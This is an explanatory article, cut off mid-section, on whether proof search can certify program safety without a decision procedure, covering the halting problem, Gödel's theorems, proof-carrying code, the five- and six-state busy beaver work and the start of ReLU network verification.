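# Can listing proofs certify safety when no decision procedure exists?

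## Listing proofs and deciding questions

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system behaves as it should. An engineer writes a mathematical description of the system and a formal specification of what it must or must not do, then looks for a proof that the description satisfies the specification. The proof is exact enough for a computer to check, but finding it is harder than checking it. Logicians have known since the 1930s that a computer can list all the statements that follow from a given set of axioms. They have also known that, for most reasonably strong axiom systems, no program can determine for every statement whether it will appear on the list. This limit also applies to statements about program safety.

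Proofs can certify that particular systems are safe even when no program can decide the question for every system. If a search finds a correct proof that a system never does some harmful thing, then that system, as described, never does it. But some safe systems have no proof of their safety in the theory the search uses. If a search has found no proof after a year, the system may be unsafe, it may be safe but have no such proof, or the search may not have reached the proof yet.

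*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that people should build artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) only in forms that provably meet human requirements. The argument relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. No system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and checking a proof takes only cheap, reliable hardware. How widely the argument applies depends on results in logic that predate computers.

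### Formal theories and proof checkers

A formal theory has a precise language, axioms and rules of inference, and a program can recognise its axioms and correct steps. The usual language is first-order logic, which builds sentences from names, function and relation symbols, "and", "or", "not", "if … then", "for every x" and "there is an x". *Foundations* (Avigad 2020), a handbook chapter on the logic behind proof software, describes a version of this logic that David Hilbert and his students used in the 1920s, with fourteen patterns of axioms, such as A → (B → A), and three rules. The best known rule, modus ponens, derives B from A and A → B. A theory of a particular subject adds its own axioms. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, adds the basic laws of addition and multiplication and the principle of induction.

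A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Its last line is a theorem. A proof checker is a program that tests whether a given text is a correct proof of a given statement. It goes down the list and compares each line with the axiom patterns. If none fits, it checks whether the line follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. The list is finite and each line needs finitely many comparisons, so the checker always stops with an answer. In proof assistants, which are programs for writing formal proofs, such as Lean and Isabelle, a small component called the kernel usually does this final checking.

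### A program that lists every theorem

Given a checker, a program that lists all the theorems of a theory takes four lines:

1. Set n to 1.
2. Write out every text of n symbols, in alphabetical order.
3. Run the checker on each text. If the text is a correct proof, print its last line.
4. Add 1 to n and go back to step 2.

Every theorem has a proof of finite length, so the listing reaches every theorem after a finite time, and it lists nothing else. Ordering the texts by length matters because dictionary order over the letters a and b would run a, aa, aaa and so on forever without reaching b. Yanofsky, in *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017), calls a procedure of this kind possible "though extremely inefficient". An alphabet of 100 symbols gives 10⁴⁰ texts of length 20, and any proof of interest is longer than that, so nobody looks for proofs this way.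 The algorithm matters because it would eventually find any proof in the theory that a mathematician or an AI system could find, even if they may find it far sooner.

Logicians call a set recursively enumerable (r.e.), or computably enumerable, when a program can list its members one by one, possibly forever. The theorems of a formal theory form such a set. A decision procedure is a program that halts with the right answer, yes or no, on every question of a given kind. A set is decidable when there is a decision procedure for membership in it. Someone who has only a list can wait for an item to appear. If it appears, the answer is yes, but until then they have no answer.

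If one program lists a set and another lists everything outside it, running the two programs in alternation decides whether any given item is in the set, because the item must appear on exactly one of the lists after a finite time. A set is therefore decidable exactly when both it and its complement are r.e. Most of the results below follow from this.

### The halting problem

The standard example of a set that is r.e. and undecidable is the set of programs that eventually stop, which comes from Alan Turing's 1936 work. A procedure can list these programs by running the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on, printing each program when it stops. Every program that stops will eventually be run for enough steps to be printed.

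No decision procedure can tell, for every program A, whether A halts when it runs on its own text. *Incompleteness Ex Machina* (Oberhoff, 2019) gives the following argument. If a program H could always tell, we could build a program D that takes a program text A as input and runs H on it. D loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "does not halt". Suppose D runs on its own text. If D halts, H must have output "does not halt", and if D loops forever, H must have output "halts". H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

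It follows that no program can list all the programs that run for ever. If one could, we could write H by searching that list and the list of halting programs in parallel.

### Every valid sentence has a proof, and no program decides validity

A sentence of first-order logic is valid if it is true whatever its symbols mean: for every non-empty collection of objects and every interpretation of the names, functions and relations. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every valid sentence has a proof. More generally, if a sentence A is true in every structure in which a set of axioms Γ is true, then Γ proves A. This is the completeness theorem. Its converse, soundness, is much easier, and together they give

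Γ ⊢ A if and only if Γ ⊨ A,

where ⊢ stands for "proves" and ⊨ for "makes true in every structure". The listing algorithm, run with no axioms beyond those of logic itself, thus prints the valid sentences and no others.

Seven years later Alonzo Church and Turing independently showed that validity has no decision procedure. One proof uses Robinson's Q, a finite set of axioms about addition and multiplication that suffice for any particular calculation. For a machine M, let h(M) be the sentence of arithmetic "some number codes a complete run of M that ends in a halt". *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem via Undecidability of the Halting Problem* describes how to build a formula of this kind from little more than +, ×, < and the logical symbols. If M halts, its run can be verified step by step from the axioms of Q, so Q proves h(M). If M does not halt, h(M) is false of the whole numbers, while the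 axioms of Q are true of them, so Q does not prove h(M). Since Q is finite, its axioms can be joined into one sentence, and "if Q, then h(M)" is valid exactly when M halts. A decision procedure for validity would therefore also decide halting, which no procedure can do.

The two theorems are compatible. Every valid sentence appears on the list, by Gödel's completeness theorem, but no program can decide in every case whether a sentence will appear, by Church's and Turing's theorem. A sentence that is not valid is false in some structure, but that structure may be infinite, and no program can list exactly the sentences that are not valid. Avigad points out that a single two-place relation symbol is enough to make provability undecidable, since the relation could be set membership, and set theory can describe any Turing machine.

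The word "complete" has three meanings here. A logic is complete when every valid sentence has a proof in it, and first-order logic is complete in this sense. A theory is complete when it proves or refutes every sentence of its language. First-order logic with no further axioms is not complete in this second sense, because it neither proves nor refutes "there are at least two things", since some structures have one object and others have more. Engineers who build verification tools call a verifier complete when it certifies every safe system, and sound when it certifies only safe systems. Neither property is enough to make a verifier useful, because one that rejects every system is sound and one that accepts every system is complete. A verifier that is sound, complete and certain to halt is a decision procedure for safety.

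### When the search has to end

A theory T is decidable if it is consistent (proves no contradiction), complete, and has an r.e. set of axioms. To decide whether a sentence A is a theorem, we run the listing algorithm until either A or its negation appears. One of them will appear because T is complete, and only one will because T is consistent. If A appears, it is a theorem; if its negation appears, A is not a theorem. If a program can list the axioms but not recognise them, the algorithm admits at stage n only the axioms listed in the first n steps.

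Dense orders without endpoints are a good example. The language has one relation, <, and the axioms require that

- nothing is less than itself;
- if x < y and y < z, then x < z;
- of two different points, one is less than the other;
- between any two points lies a third;
- every point has one below it and one above it.

The fractions in their usual order satisfy all five axioms. Georg Cantor showed that any two countable orders that satisfy them have the same shape. One can match two such orders by pairing a point of one with a point of the other that sits in the same position relative to the points already paired. Such a point always exists because the orders have no gaps and no ends. Alternating which order the next point is chosen from ensures that every point gets a partner. If the axioms neither proved nor refuted some sentence A, then by the completeness theorem, and a companion result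 that lets one keep to countable structures, A would be true in one countable dense order and false in another. But those two orders have the same shape, so the same sentences are true in both. The theory is therefore complete, and hence decidable. For example, the negation of "there is a first point" will eventually appear on the list.

The search program is the same as before, but whether it must stop depends on the theory. Avigad lists other decidable theories, including the whole numbers with addition but not multiplication, and the real numbers with both. The theory of the whole numbers with both addition and multiplication is undecidable.

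### No computable limit on the length of proofs

In an undecidable theory, a time limit cannot solve the problem of endless searches, because no algorithm can work out from any given statement how long to look for a proof before concluding that there is none.

Suppose there were a computable function f such that every theorem A had a proof of at most f(A) symbols. We could then decide whether any sentence A is a theorem by computing f(A) and checking each of the finitely many texts up to that length. If one of them is a proof of A, the answer is yes, and otherwise it is no. That would be a decision procedure, and the theory has none, so no such f exists.

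In an undecidable theory, for any computable function of a statement's length n, such as 2ⁿ or a tower of exponents n storeys high, infinitely many theorems have no proof shorter than the function's value. If there were only finitely many, a program could store these exceptions in a table and decide every other statement by checking all proofs up to that length, so the theory would be decidable. A decidable theory always has a computable limit on the length of its shortest proofs, because a program can run the decision procedure and, if the answer is yes, search for the shortest proof and measure it.

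If an exhaustive search through all texts of up to a million symbols finds no proof, a longer one may still exist, so the search doesn't justify answering "no". Faster hardware or a better prover can extend the search but doesn't remove this limitation, because the length of a theorem's shortest proof in a given theory doesn't depend on how the search is done.

### Safety as a statement about every step

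A safety property is a statement that a system never enters a bad state. For example, a program never writes outside its own memory, or two trains are never on the same stretch of track. "Never" means that for every number t, the state after t steps is not bad, so the statement covers infinitely many moments.

If a program enters a bad state at step 1,000, running it for 1,000 steps will reveal the violation. Running more and more programs for more and more steps therefore eventually lists every unsafe program, so the unsafe programs are r.e., but the safe programs are not. To see why, take any program M and build a new one that runs M without entering the bad state, then enters it if M halts. The new program is safe exactly when M runs for ever, so a procedure that listed all safe programs could be used to list all programs that run for ever, which is impossible. (Rice's theorem extends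 the undecidability to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.) The argument assumes unlimited memory. A machine with fixed memory has finitely many states, which could in principle all be checked, but one kilobyte already allows 2⁸¹⁹² of them.

So no program lists the safe programs. But a program can list those that a given theory proves safe, by running the listing algorithm and printing P whenever a line of the form "P never enters a bad state" appears.

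A finite proof that covers infinitely many steps usually relies on an invariant, a set of states that contains the starting state, contains no bad state, and cannot be left. Suppose that a counter starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at every step, and that 7 is the bad state. The even numbers are an invariant because 0 is even, 7 is not, and adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. By induction, the counter never reaches 7, and proving this requires no simulation. An invariant is one kind of certificate, a finite object from which a checker can confirm a claim. Checking that a set of states is an invariant is often routine, but finding one is hard, and no general method does it for every safe program.

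### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931) now follows in a few lines. Let T be a formal theory that can express statements about programs and proves only true ones. If T were complete, one could decide whether any program M halts by listing T's theorems until "M halts" or "M does not halt" appeared. Turing's result rules that out, so for some M, T proves neither sentence. Computer scientists tend to prefer this derivation, and Dowek, in *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023), thinks it is probably enough for an elementary course.

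The M that T leaves undecided must run forever, because if it halted, a theory with basic arithmetic could trace the run and prove that it halts. So the true statement that T cannot prove is that M never halts. Safety statements have the same form, since they also claim that something never happens. An algorithm can list the programs that T proves safe, but no algorithm can list exactly the safe programs, so some safe program has no proof of safety in T.

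In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) checked both of Gödel's theorems in Lean. Their version of the first theorem requires only three things of a theory T. A program must be able to recognise T's axioms, every statement T proves of the form "this computation halts" must be true, and T must contain a theory called R₀. R₀ amounts to the addition and multiplication tables, the fact that different numerals stand for different numbers, and, for each number, a statement of which numbers lie below it.

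In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser weakened the requirement of truth to consistency. Aaronson, in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, derives this stronger result from a variant of the halting problem. The task is to accept any machine that accepts, reject any machine that rejects, and give either answer for a machine that runs forever. No program Q can do this. If one did, we could build a program P that takes a program's text, uses Q to judge that program when run on its own text, and returns the opposite answer. P would then halt when run on its own text, because Q always answers, but Q's answer about that run would be wrong. Yet a complete and consistent theory would let us do the task by searching for a proof or a disproof of "M accepts". The search would always end, and its answer would be right whenever M stops, because the theory could prove the result of M's finite run and a wrong answer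 would contradict that proof.

Suppose a theory with basic arithmetic proves that P never enters a bad state, but P enters one at step 1,000. The theory can also prove that P enters a bad state, by replaying those steps, so it is inconsistent. A consistent theory with basic arithmetic therefore never certifies an unsafe program, even if some of its other theorems are false. But it can still prove that a safe program is unsafe. This would happen for some programs if the theory were what Aaronson calls "self-hating", meaning that it is consistent but proves its own inconsistency.

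Gödel's second theorem gives an example of a safe program that T does not prove safe. In Saitou and Noguchi's version, if T is consistent, has axioms that a program can recognise, and includes a modest amount of induction, then T does not prove the sentence that expresses its own consistency. A program that lists the theorems of T and enters a bad state if "0 = 1" ever appears is safe if T is consistent, but T does not prove that it is safe. A stronger theory may prove it. For example, the usual axioms of set theory prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But the stronger theory has its own safe program that it does not prove safe, and the same is true of each stronger theory after it.

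In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro argue that where no proof of safety exists, malicious AI will very likely find and exploit the vulnerabilities. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for ordinary software, because the most common reason a proof fails is a bug, but it isn't logically necessary. The program that waits for "0 = 1" has no vulnerability to find, yet T does not prove it safe.

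Avigad knows of no published theorem, apart from those logicians designed for the purpose, that can be stated naturally in primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory much weaker than Peano's, but not proved there. This is encouraging evidence that the gap seldom matters outside such purpose-built examples, but the sample is biased in the theory's favor because mathematicians publish what somebody has managed to prove. A fairer sample would include every program of a given size, as the recent proof about five-state Turing machines did.

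### Untrusted provers and trusted checkers

Checking a proof always ends and searching for one may not, so it makes sense to give the two jobs to different parties. Necula and Lee (1996) built a system that does this, called proof-carrying code, and described it in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. It is for an operating system that has to run a stranger's code inside its kernel (the core of the operating system, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant), where a stray memory access can do great damage. The operating system publishes a safety policy, and the stranger sends the code with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The operating system checks the proof and, if it is correct, runs the code at full speed with no further safety checks.

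In one of their examples, each user process owns a table entry consisting of a tag and a data word. The process may read both, but may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. A user supplies seven machine instructions that add 1 to the data word when that is allowed. A simple program then works through the instructions from last to first, collecting the conditions for each to be safe. Before a load, the address must be readable, and before a store, it must be writable. At a branch, the program collects the conditions for both paths. The result is a single formula: for all starting register values and memory contents, if the operating system's guarantees hold, then both reads are legal, and so is the write if the tag is not zero. This formula is easy to prove, but the proof has to include a step about 64-bit arithmetic, because the code adds 8 to an address and later subtracts it.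 On a 64-bit machine, that restores the original address only if it was a proper 64-bit value.

The operating system computes the formula itself from the code it receives, instead of relying on the stranger's version, and checks that the proof proves exactly that formula. Tampering with the code almost always changes the formula, so the old proof no longer proves it. If someone changes both the code and the proof so that they still match, the new code is also safe.

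A checker written in about five pages of C took 1.4 milliseconds to check the proof in this example. Necula and Lee also tried four network packet filters, small routines of 8 to 47 instructions that pick out the packets an application needs. Checking took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds. Their theorem prover, which they describe as a toy, took about 5 to 10 seconds to generate the proofs when it needed no human help. Finding these easy proofs therefore took thousands of times as long as checking them.

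The filters were easy because their branches only went forward. Each run ended within a few dozen steps, so a claim that something "never" happens had to cover all possible inputs but not unlimited time. Loops are harder. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula considers a routine that adds up the integers in a list. The producer of the code has to attach an invariant for the loop, which states that one register always holds a list of the right type and another an integer. The checker can confirm that the invariant holds at the outset and that each pass preserves it. Necula writes that finding strong enough invariants is in general very hard and is the main difficulty in certification. The difficulty caused by undecidability falls entirely on the producer, who may use computationally intensive analysis, human insight or brute force, and may fail. The receiver's algorithm halts on every input, and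 the receiver doesn't need to know how the producer found the proof or whether the producer is honest.

The receiver of a proof must still trust the checker, the axioms, the specification, the model of the system and the hardware. These make up the proof's trusted base, and an error in any of them could make the conclusion of a checked proof false. The checker can be small, though even small checkers can have bugs. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system for proof-carrying code in which the logic, the definition of safety and the checker together come to fewer than 2,700 lines. Necula admits to having chosen the axioms for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly", adding them as the need arose, and a rule that held for ordinary integers but not for 64-bit ones could have let unsafe code through with a proof that passed the check. The widest gap is in the model of the machine. Necula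 and Lee proved things about an abstract processor that halts at any illegal memory access and has no cache, pipeline or timing. A valid proof rules out every illegal access on that processor, but it doesn't show whether the code leaks a secret through its running time.

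## Five-state Turing machines: proving that a program never halts

In 2024 the bbchallenge collaboration, an online group, determined which Turing machines with five states and two symbols halt when started on a blank tape. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) explain the proof in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, and they checked it with the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq). No decision procedure for halting exists, but the collaboration still proved that about 133 million machines run forever. Running forever is a safety property if halting is the bad state. The proof had to cover every machine of a given size, so the collaboration could not leave out the difficult ones.

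A Turing machine works on a tape of cells that is endless in both directions. Each cell holds 0 or 1, and all start at 0. A head sits on one cell, and the machine is in one of its states, beginning with A. For each state and symbol under the head, a table gives the symbol to write, whether to move one cell left or right, and the next state. If the table has no entry for the current state and symbol, the machine halts.

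### The busy beaver function

In 1962 Tibor Radó defined S(n) as the largest number of steps that an n-state machine can take on a blank tape before it halts. Machines that never halt don't count. There are finitely many n-state machines, so the maximum exists, but no program computes it for every n. With such a program, one could take any machine, count its states, compute S(n) and run the machine for that many steps. If it was still running, it would never halt. That would be a decision procedure for halting. (Starting from a blank tape makes the problem no easier, because a machine can begin by writing its own input.)

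Mathematicians can still find individual values, and the first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, so S(5) is at least that large. To prove that it is no larger, someone had to show that every five-state machine still running after that many steps runs forever. Allen Brady, who had determined S(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it.

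A five-state table has ten entries. Each is either missing or one of 20 instructions (two symbols to write, two directions, five next states), which gives 21¹⁰ = 16,679,880,978,201 tables. Most of them differ only in entries the machine never uses, so the collaboration used a method from Brady's doctoral thesis that fills in the table only as needed. It starts with an empty table, which halts immediately because it has no entry for state A and symbol 0, and tries each way of filling that entry. Whenever one of the resulting machines halts at another missing entry, the method branches again. If a machine provably never halts, it never reaches its missing entries, so the branch ends. For example, if the first entry is "write 0, move right, stay in A", the head moves right forever, so the 21⁹ tables with that entry (about 794 billion) don't need to be checked separately. The method also avoids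 relabelled copies by naming states in the order in which the machine first visits them, and it counts each pair of mirror images once.

This leaves 181,385,789 machines, of which 48,379,894 halt and 133,005,895 do not. Nobody could have drawn up the list in advance, because whether to branch at a machine depends on whether it halts.

### Deciders that may answer "unknown"

The collaboration's main tools were programs it called deciders. A decider takes a machine, always stops, and outputs "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". The first two answers must be right, but a decider may output "unknown" for any machine. A decider that never output "unknown" would be a decision procedure for halting, which can't exist, so every decider leaves some machines unsettled. The collaboration ran each machine through several deciders in sequence until one gave a definite answer.

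The simplest kind runs the machine for a limited number of steps and looks for a loop. If the same state, head position and tape contents occur twice, the machine will repeat the same cycle forever. More commonly, the machine repeats a pattern while shifting along the tape into fresh cells. This method settled 96.7% of the list, including nearly all the machines that halt, since more than 99.99% of those stop within 4,100 steps. Almost all the remaining work concerned machines that run forever without an obvious loop.

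Almost all the other deciders look for an invariant, using a method that the collaboration calls Closed Tape Language. The invariant is a set of configurations, where a configuration is the machine's state, head position and tape contents at one moment. The set is closed, meaning that no step leads out of it, and it excludes the bad configurations, which are those in which the machine halts. Barrier certificates for physical systems rest on the same idea.

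### A worked invariant

This three-state machine is small enough to check by hand:

| State | If the head reads 0 | If the head reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move left, go to C | write 1, move right, go to B |
| C | halt | write 1, move left, go to A |

The machine builds a block of 1s, with two after 2 steps, four after 7 and six after 16. In state B the head moves to the right end of the block, adds a 1 and turns back. Moving left, it alternates between states C and A. If it moved past the left end in state C, it would read a 0 and halt. In the first few sweeps it moves past the left end in state A, adds a 1 and turns back. The block keeps growing, so no configuration ever recurs, and watching a thousand sweeps would not prove what happens in the next one.

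The invariant is easier to state if we picture the head standing between two cells and facing the one it is about to read. It faces left in states A and C, and right in state B. The set consists of all configurations in which the 1s form a single unbroken block (or there are none), the head is inside the block or at one of its ends, and

- in state A, the number of 1s on each side of the head is even;
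- in state B, the total number of 1s is odd, and at least one is to the left of the head;
- in state C, the number of 1s on each side of the head is odd.

The starting configuration is in the set, because in state A on a blank tape there are zero 1s on each side, and zero is even. No configuration in the set halts. The machine halts only if it reads a 0 in state C, but in state C an odd number of 1s lies to the left, so there is at least one 1 there, and the head is facing it.

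It remains to check that no step leads out of the set:

- A facing a 1 moves past it and becomes C. Each even count changes by one, so both are now odd.
- A facing a 0 is at the left end of the block. It writes a 1 there and turns right as B. The total was even and is now odd, and the new 1 is on the left.
- B facing a 1 moves past it. The total stays odd.
- B facing a 0 has all the 1s, an odd number, on its left. It writes a 1 and turns left as C, with an odd number on the left and one on the right.
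- C facing a 1 moves past it and becomes A. Both counts change by one and are now even.

By induction, the machine never halts. The set also contains configurations that the machine never reaches, such as state A with two 1s on the left and none on the right. The proof still holds with these extra configurations, and allowing them makes the set simple enough to describe and check.

### How programs find invariants

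The most productive of the invariant-finding deciders keeps track only of the state, the symbol under the head, and a window of n cells on each side. When the head moves right, a cell with unknown contents enters the far end of the right-hand window. The decider allows every symbol there that makes the window match a string it has already recorded on that side. It keeps adding windows until no new ones appear, in which case the machine never halts, or until one leads to a missing entry. In the second case the answer is "unknown", because the real machine may never reach that window. The search always ends because there are only finitely many windows.

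Another decider cuts the tape into blocks of equal length and, when the same block repeats at least a set number of times, say three, replaces the run with "this block, three or more times". With two-cell blocks, it would find an invariant for the three-state machine above, since counting in pairs tracks whether a number is odd or even. A separate search program found the block lengths and thresholds that worked, and Coq only had to confirm the results.

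For 40 machines, the Coq proof contains certificates prepared in advance, so it does no searching. The certificates are finite automata, simple devices that read a configuration as a string of symbols and accept or reject it. Contributors found some of them by weeks of brute force and made others by hand. Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code divides the work in the same way, with the code's producer supplying a proof that the recipient only has to check.

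| Method | Machines settled | Share of all machines |
|---|---|---|
| Running the machine and looking for loops | 175,373,810 | 96.69% |
| Windows around the head | 6,005,142 | 3.31% |
| Repeated blocks | 6,577 | 0.004% |
| Finite automata | 23 | under 0.001% |
| Automata that also keep a running total | 17 | under 0.001% |
| Longer runs, up to 47,176,870 steps (all halt) | 183 | under 0.001% |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 | under 0.001% |
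| Individual proofs | 13 | under 0.001% |

A machine's appearance is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove whether it halts. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a machine whose first 10,000 steps look extremely complex. Working backwards from the configurations in which it would halt leads to a contradiction after three steps. The machine could therefore halt only within its first few steps, and since it didn't, it never halts.

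### The last thirteen machines

None of the deciders could settle thirteen of the machines. All thirteen were among the 43 five-state machines that a program by Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, had left unsolved in 2003. He had marked some of the thirteen as easy to prove by hand. Five of them keep three numbers on the tape in a fixed linear relation and would halt if the relation failed. Another five run two binary counters and would halt if one overflowed at the wrong moment. Skelet #10 runs two counters that represent numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers, and would halt if they went out of sync.

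Skelet #1 eventually loops, which is the behavior the simplest decider checks for. But it runs for about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a pattern that repeats every 8,468,569,863 steps, shifted along the tape. Simulating it step by step, at 10¹⁸ steps a second, would take about 10²⁶ years to reach the first repetition. Pavel Kropitz and Shawn Ligocki found the loop by accelerated simulation, which uses rules about the machine's behavior to skip many steps at once. Maja Kądziołka then turned their analysis into a Coq proof.

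Skelet #17, the last machine to be solved, stores a list of whole numbers on its tape. It writes each number n as n copies of "10" and puts a single 1 between neighbours. The list changes by complicated rules related to Gray code, a way of counting in binary that changes only one digit at a time. The machine halts if the first two numbers are both 0 and all the others are even, so the proof has to show that this never happens. A contributor called savask worked out this description, Chris Xu published a proof, and another contributor, mxdys, wrote a different one in almost 7,000 lines of Coq. An informal argument suggests that no finite automaton can describe an invariant for this machine. If so, most of the deciders would have failed on it however long they ran.

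mxdys put together the whole Coq proof. It proves that the enumeration and the deciders are correct and then runs them, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Someone who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file that defines Turing machines and states the theorem. The proof adds one axiom to Coq's logic, that two functions are equal if they agree at every point. By contrast, Brady's 1983 proof that S(4) = 107 ended with a group of machines that he had examined in "voluminous printouts" until he was satisfied that none would stop, and the Coq proof confirms that he was right.

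According to the July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's monthly digest, *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's model Claude in July 2026 to translate the five-state proof into Lean, except for the parts on Skelet #1 and Skelet #17, which followed later that month. A bug in Coq's kernel would therefore no longer be enough to undermine the result.

### A table of answers

The halting problem is trivially decidable for any single machine, because either a program that always prints "halts" or one that always prints "never halts" gives the right answer. For any finite set of machines, there is a table of correct answers that a program could look up. Turing's theorem applies only to infinite sets of machines. But a correct table is useful only to someone who has it and can tell it from the incorrect ones.

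From 1989 on, anyone could have written a program that runs a five-state machine for 47,176,870 steps and prints "never halts" if it is still running. That program was a correct decision procedure, but nobody knew that for 35 years, until a proof gave people a reason to believe its answers. The collaboration has also published a table of all 181,385,789 machines, with the answer and the method for each. Similarly, it is trivially decidable whether one particular piece of software is safe, but its users still need a proof.

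### Machines that set theory cannot settle

The usual axioms of mathematics are those of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF. If ZF is consistent, a program that searches for a ZF proof of 0 = 1 will run forever, but ZF cannot prove that it will, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Programmers have written Turing machines that carry out such searches.

*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) describes an explicit 7,910-state machine, and ZF cannot prove that it runs forever, even with the axiom of choice. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the machine relies on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. In the same year, Stefan O'Rear produced a 748-state machine that halts only if ZF is inconsistent.

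It follows that ZF cannot determine S(748). Suppose ZF proved that S(748) = k for some number k. ZF can also prove the outcome of any finite run, including that O'Rear's machine is still running after k steps. From these two results, ZF could prove that the machine never halts, and hence that ZF is consistent. But ZF cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

Programmers have kept shrinking these machines. Andrew Wade reached 432 states in August 2025, and the record fell to 335, 254, 230 and then 215 between 11 and 21 October 2026. Language models helped to formalise the machines with 254, 230 and 215 states, and ChatGPT helped to find the first two. BusyBeaverWiki links a Rocq verification for each of these three, but for no earlier machine, including the 748-state one. The five-state proof can be carried out in ZF, so the smallest n for which ZF fails to determine S(n) is between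 6 and 215. Scott Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20.

Stronger theories have such machines too. A theory that adds axioms about very large infinite sets to ZF and the axiom of choice has one with 493 states.

### Six-state machines and open problems

Whether a far smaller machine halts can depend on a hard question of ordinary mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A 25-state machine tests the even numbers in turn and halts if it finds a counterexample, so a proof of the conjecture would also prove that the machine never halts. In September 2026 Joseph Shunia presented a 120-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false.

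The hard six-state machines turned up in the enumeration of about 33 billion machines; nobody designed them. The best known, Antihydra, in effect carries out a simple calculation. It starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2 and rounds down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. Antihydra halts if, at some point, the sequence has contained more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

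If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they would in a random sequence, Antihydra becomes less and less likely to halt as the sequence goes on. Blanchard and colleagues estimate the chance that it ever halts at about 10⁻²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁵. But the sequence isn't random, and nobody has proved that it keeps behaving as if it were. The difficulty resembles that of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a similar rule. The collaboration calls such machines Cryptids. Nobody has shown that ZF can't settle whether Antihydra halts, so an undiscovered proof may exist. Another six-state Cryptid has an estimated 2/5 chance of halting, so even a guess about its behavior is uncertain.

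With six states, a long run is even weaker evidence that a machine never halts than it was with five. The current six-state record holder does halt, but only after more steps than a tower of 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is a tower of 65,536 2s. Its discoverer, mxdys, could establish this only by proving rules about the machine's behavior.

AI systems now do much of this work. In an early test, a system proved 58 of the first 100 lemmas in the Coq proof for four-state machines. Stérin (2026) reported in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 proved 258 of all 260 in February 2026. Those lemmas already had proofs, but that summer language models also attempted six-state machines for which no proof existed.

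In August, mxdys used a language model to produce proofs for 20 undecided six-state machines, according to the August issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026). When the issue appeared, two had been confirmed and 18 were still under review. The model also produced 32 other Rocq proofs and helped find settings with which existing deciders settled ten more machines. By 4 September, mxdys had solved a family of 16 counting machines that had been under review. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of that month's progress to AI solvers. The number of undecided machines, counting equivalent ones once, fell from 1,064 at the start of August to 797 at the end of September. By 30 October it was 608, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. These totals include machines that people settled by simulation or by their own proofs, so they don't show how many the AI systems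 settled.

Google DeepMind and Cambridge researchers have built a Gemini-based system that looks for rules like Antihydra's. It simulates a machine, guesses a compact arithmetical description of its behavior, and proves the description correct in Lean. The news report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) describes its results on 11 previously undocumented six-state machines. The system found and proved rules that cover many steps at a time for all 11, but it is still unknown whether any of the machines halts.

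## ReLU networks: certificates where a decision procedure exists

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. A prototype uses 45 small neural networks to choose one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores each advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested a new verification program on these networks, which have been a standard test case ever since.

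One of the properties is that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, and flying towards the drone. This covers infinitely many combinations of distance, angle and speed, so testing can't prove it. But questions of this kind have a decision procedure, unlike the halting problem.

### From a network to linear constraints

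The ACAS Xu networks are ReLU networks. Each unit computes s, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(s), the larger of s and 0. Each network has 300 such units in six layers, and about 13,000 weights and constants.

A verifier searches for a violation, which is an input in the given region that leads to a bad output. Most of the conditions for a violation are linear. The region consists of upper and lower bounds on the five inputs. Each weighted sum is a linear equation. "Clear of conflict" has the lowest score if four linear inequalities hold, one for each other advisory. Only the ReLUs are not linear, and each of them has two linear cases:

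- the unit is active: s ≥ 0 and the output is s;
- the unit is inactive: s ≤ 0 and the output is 0.

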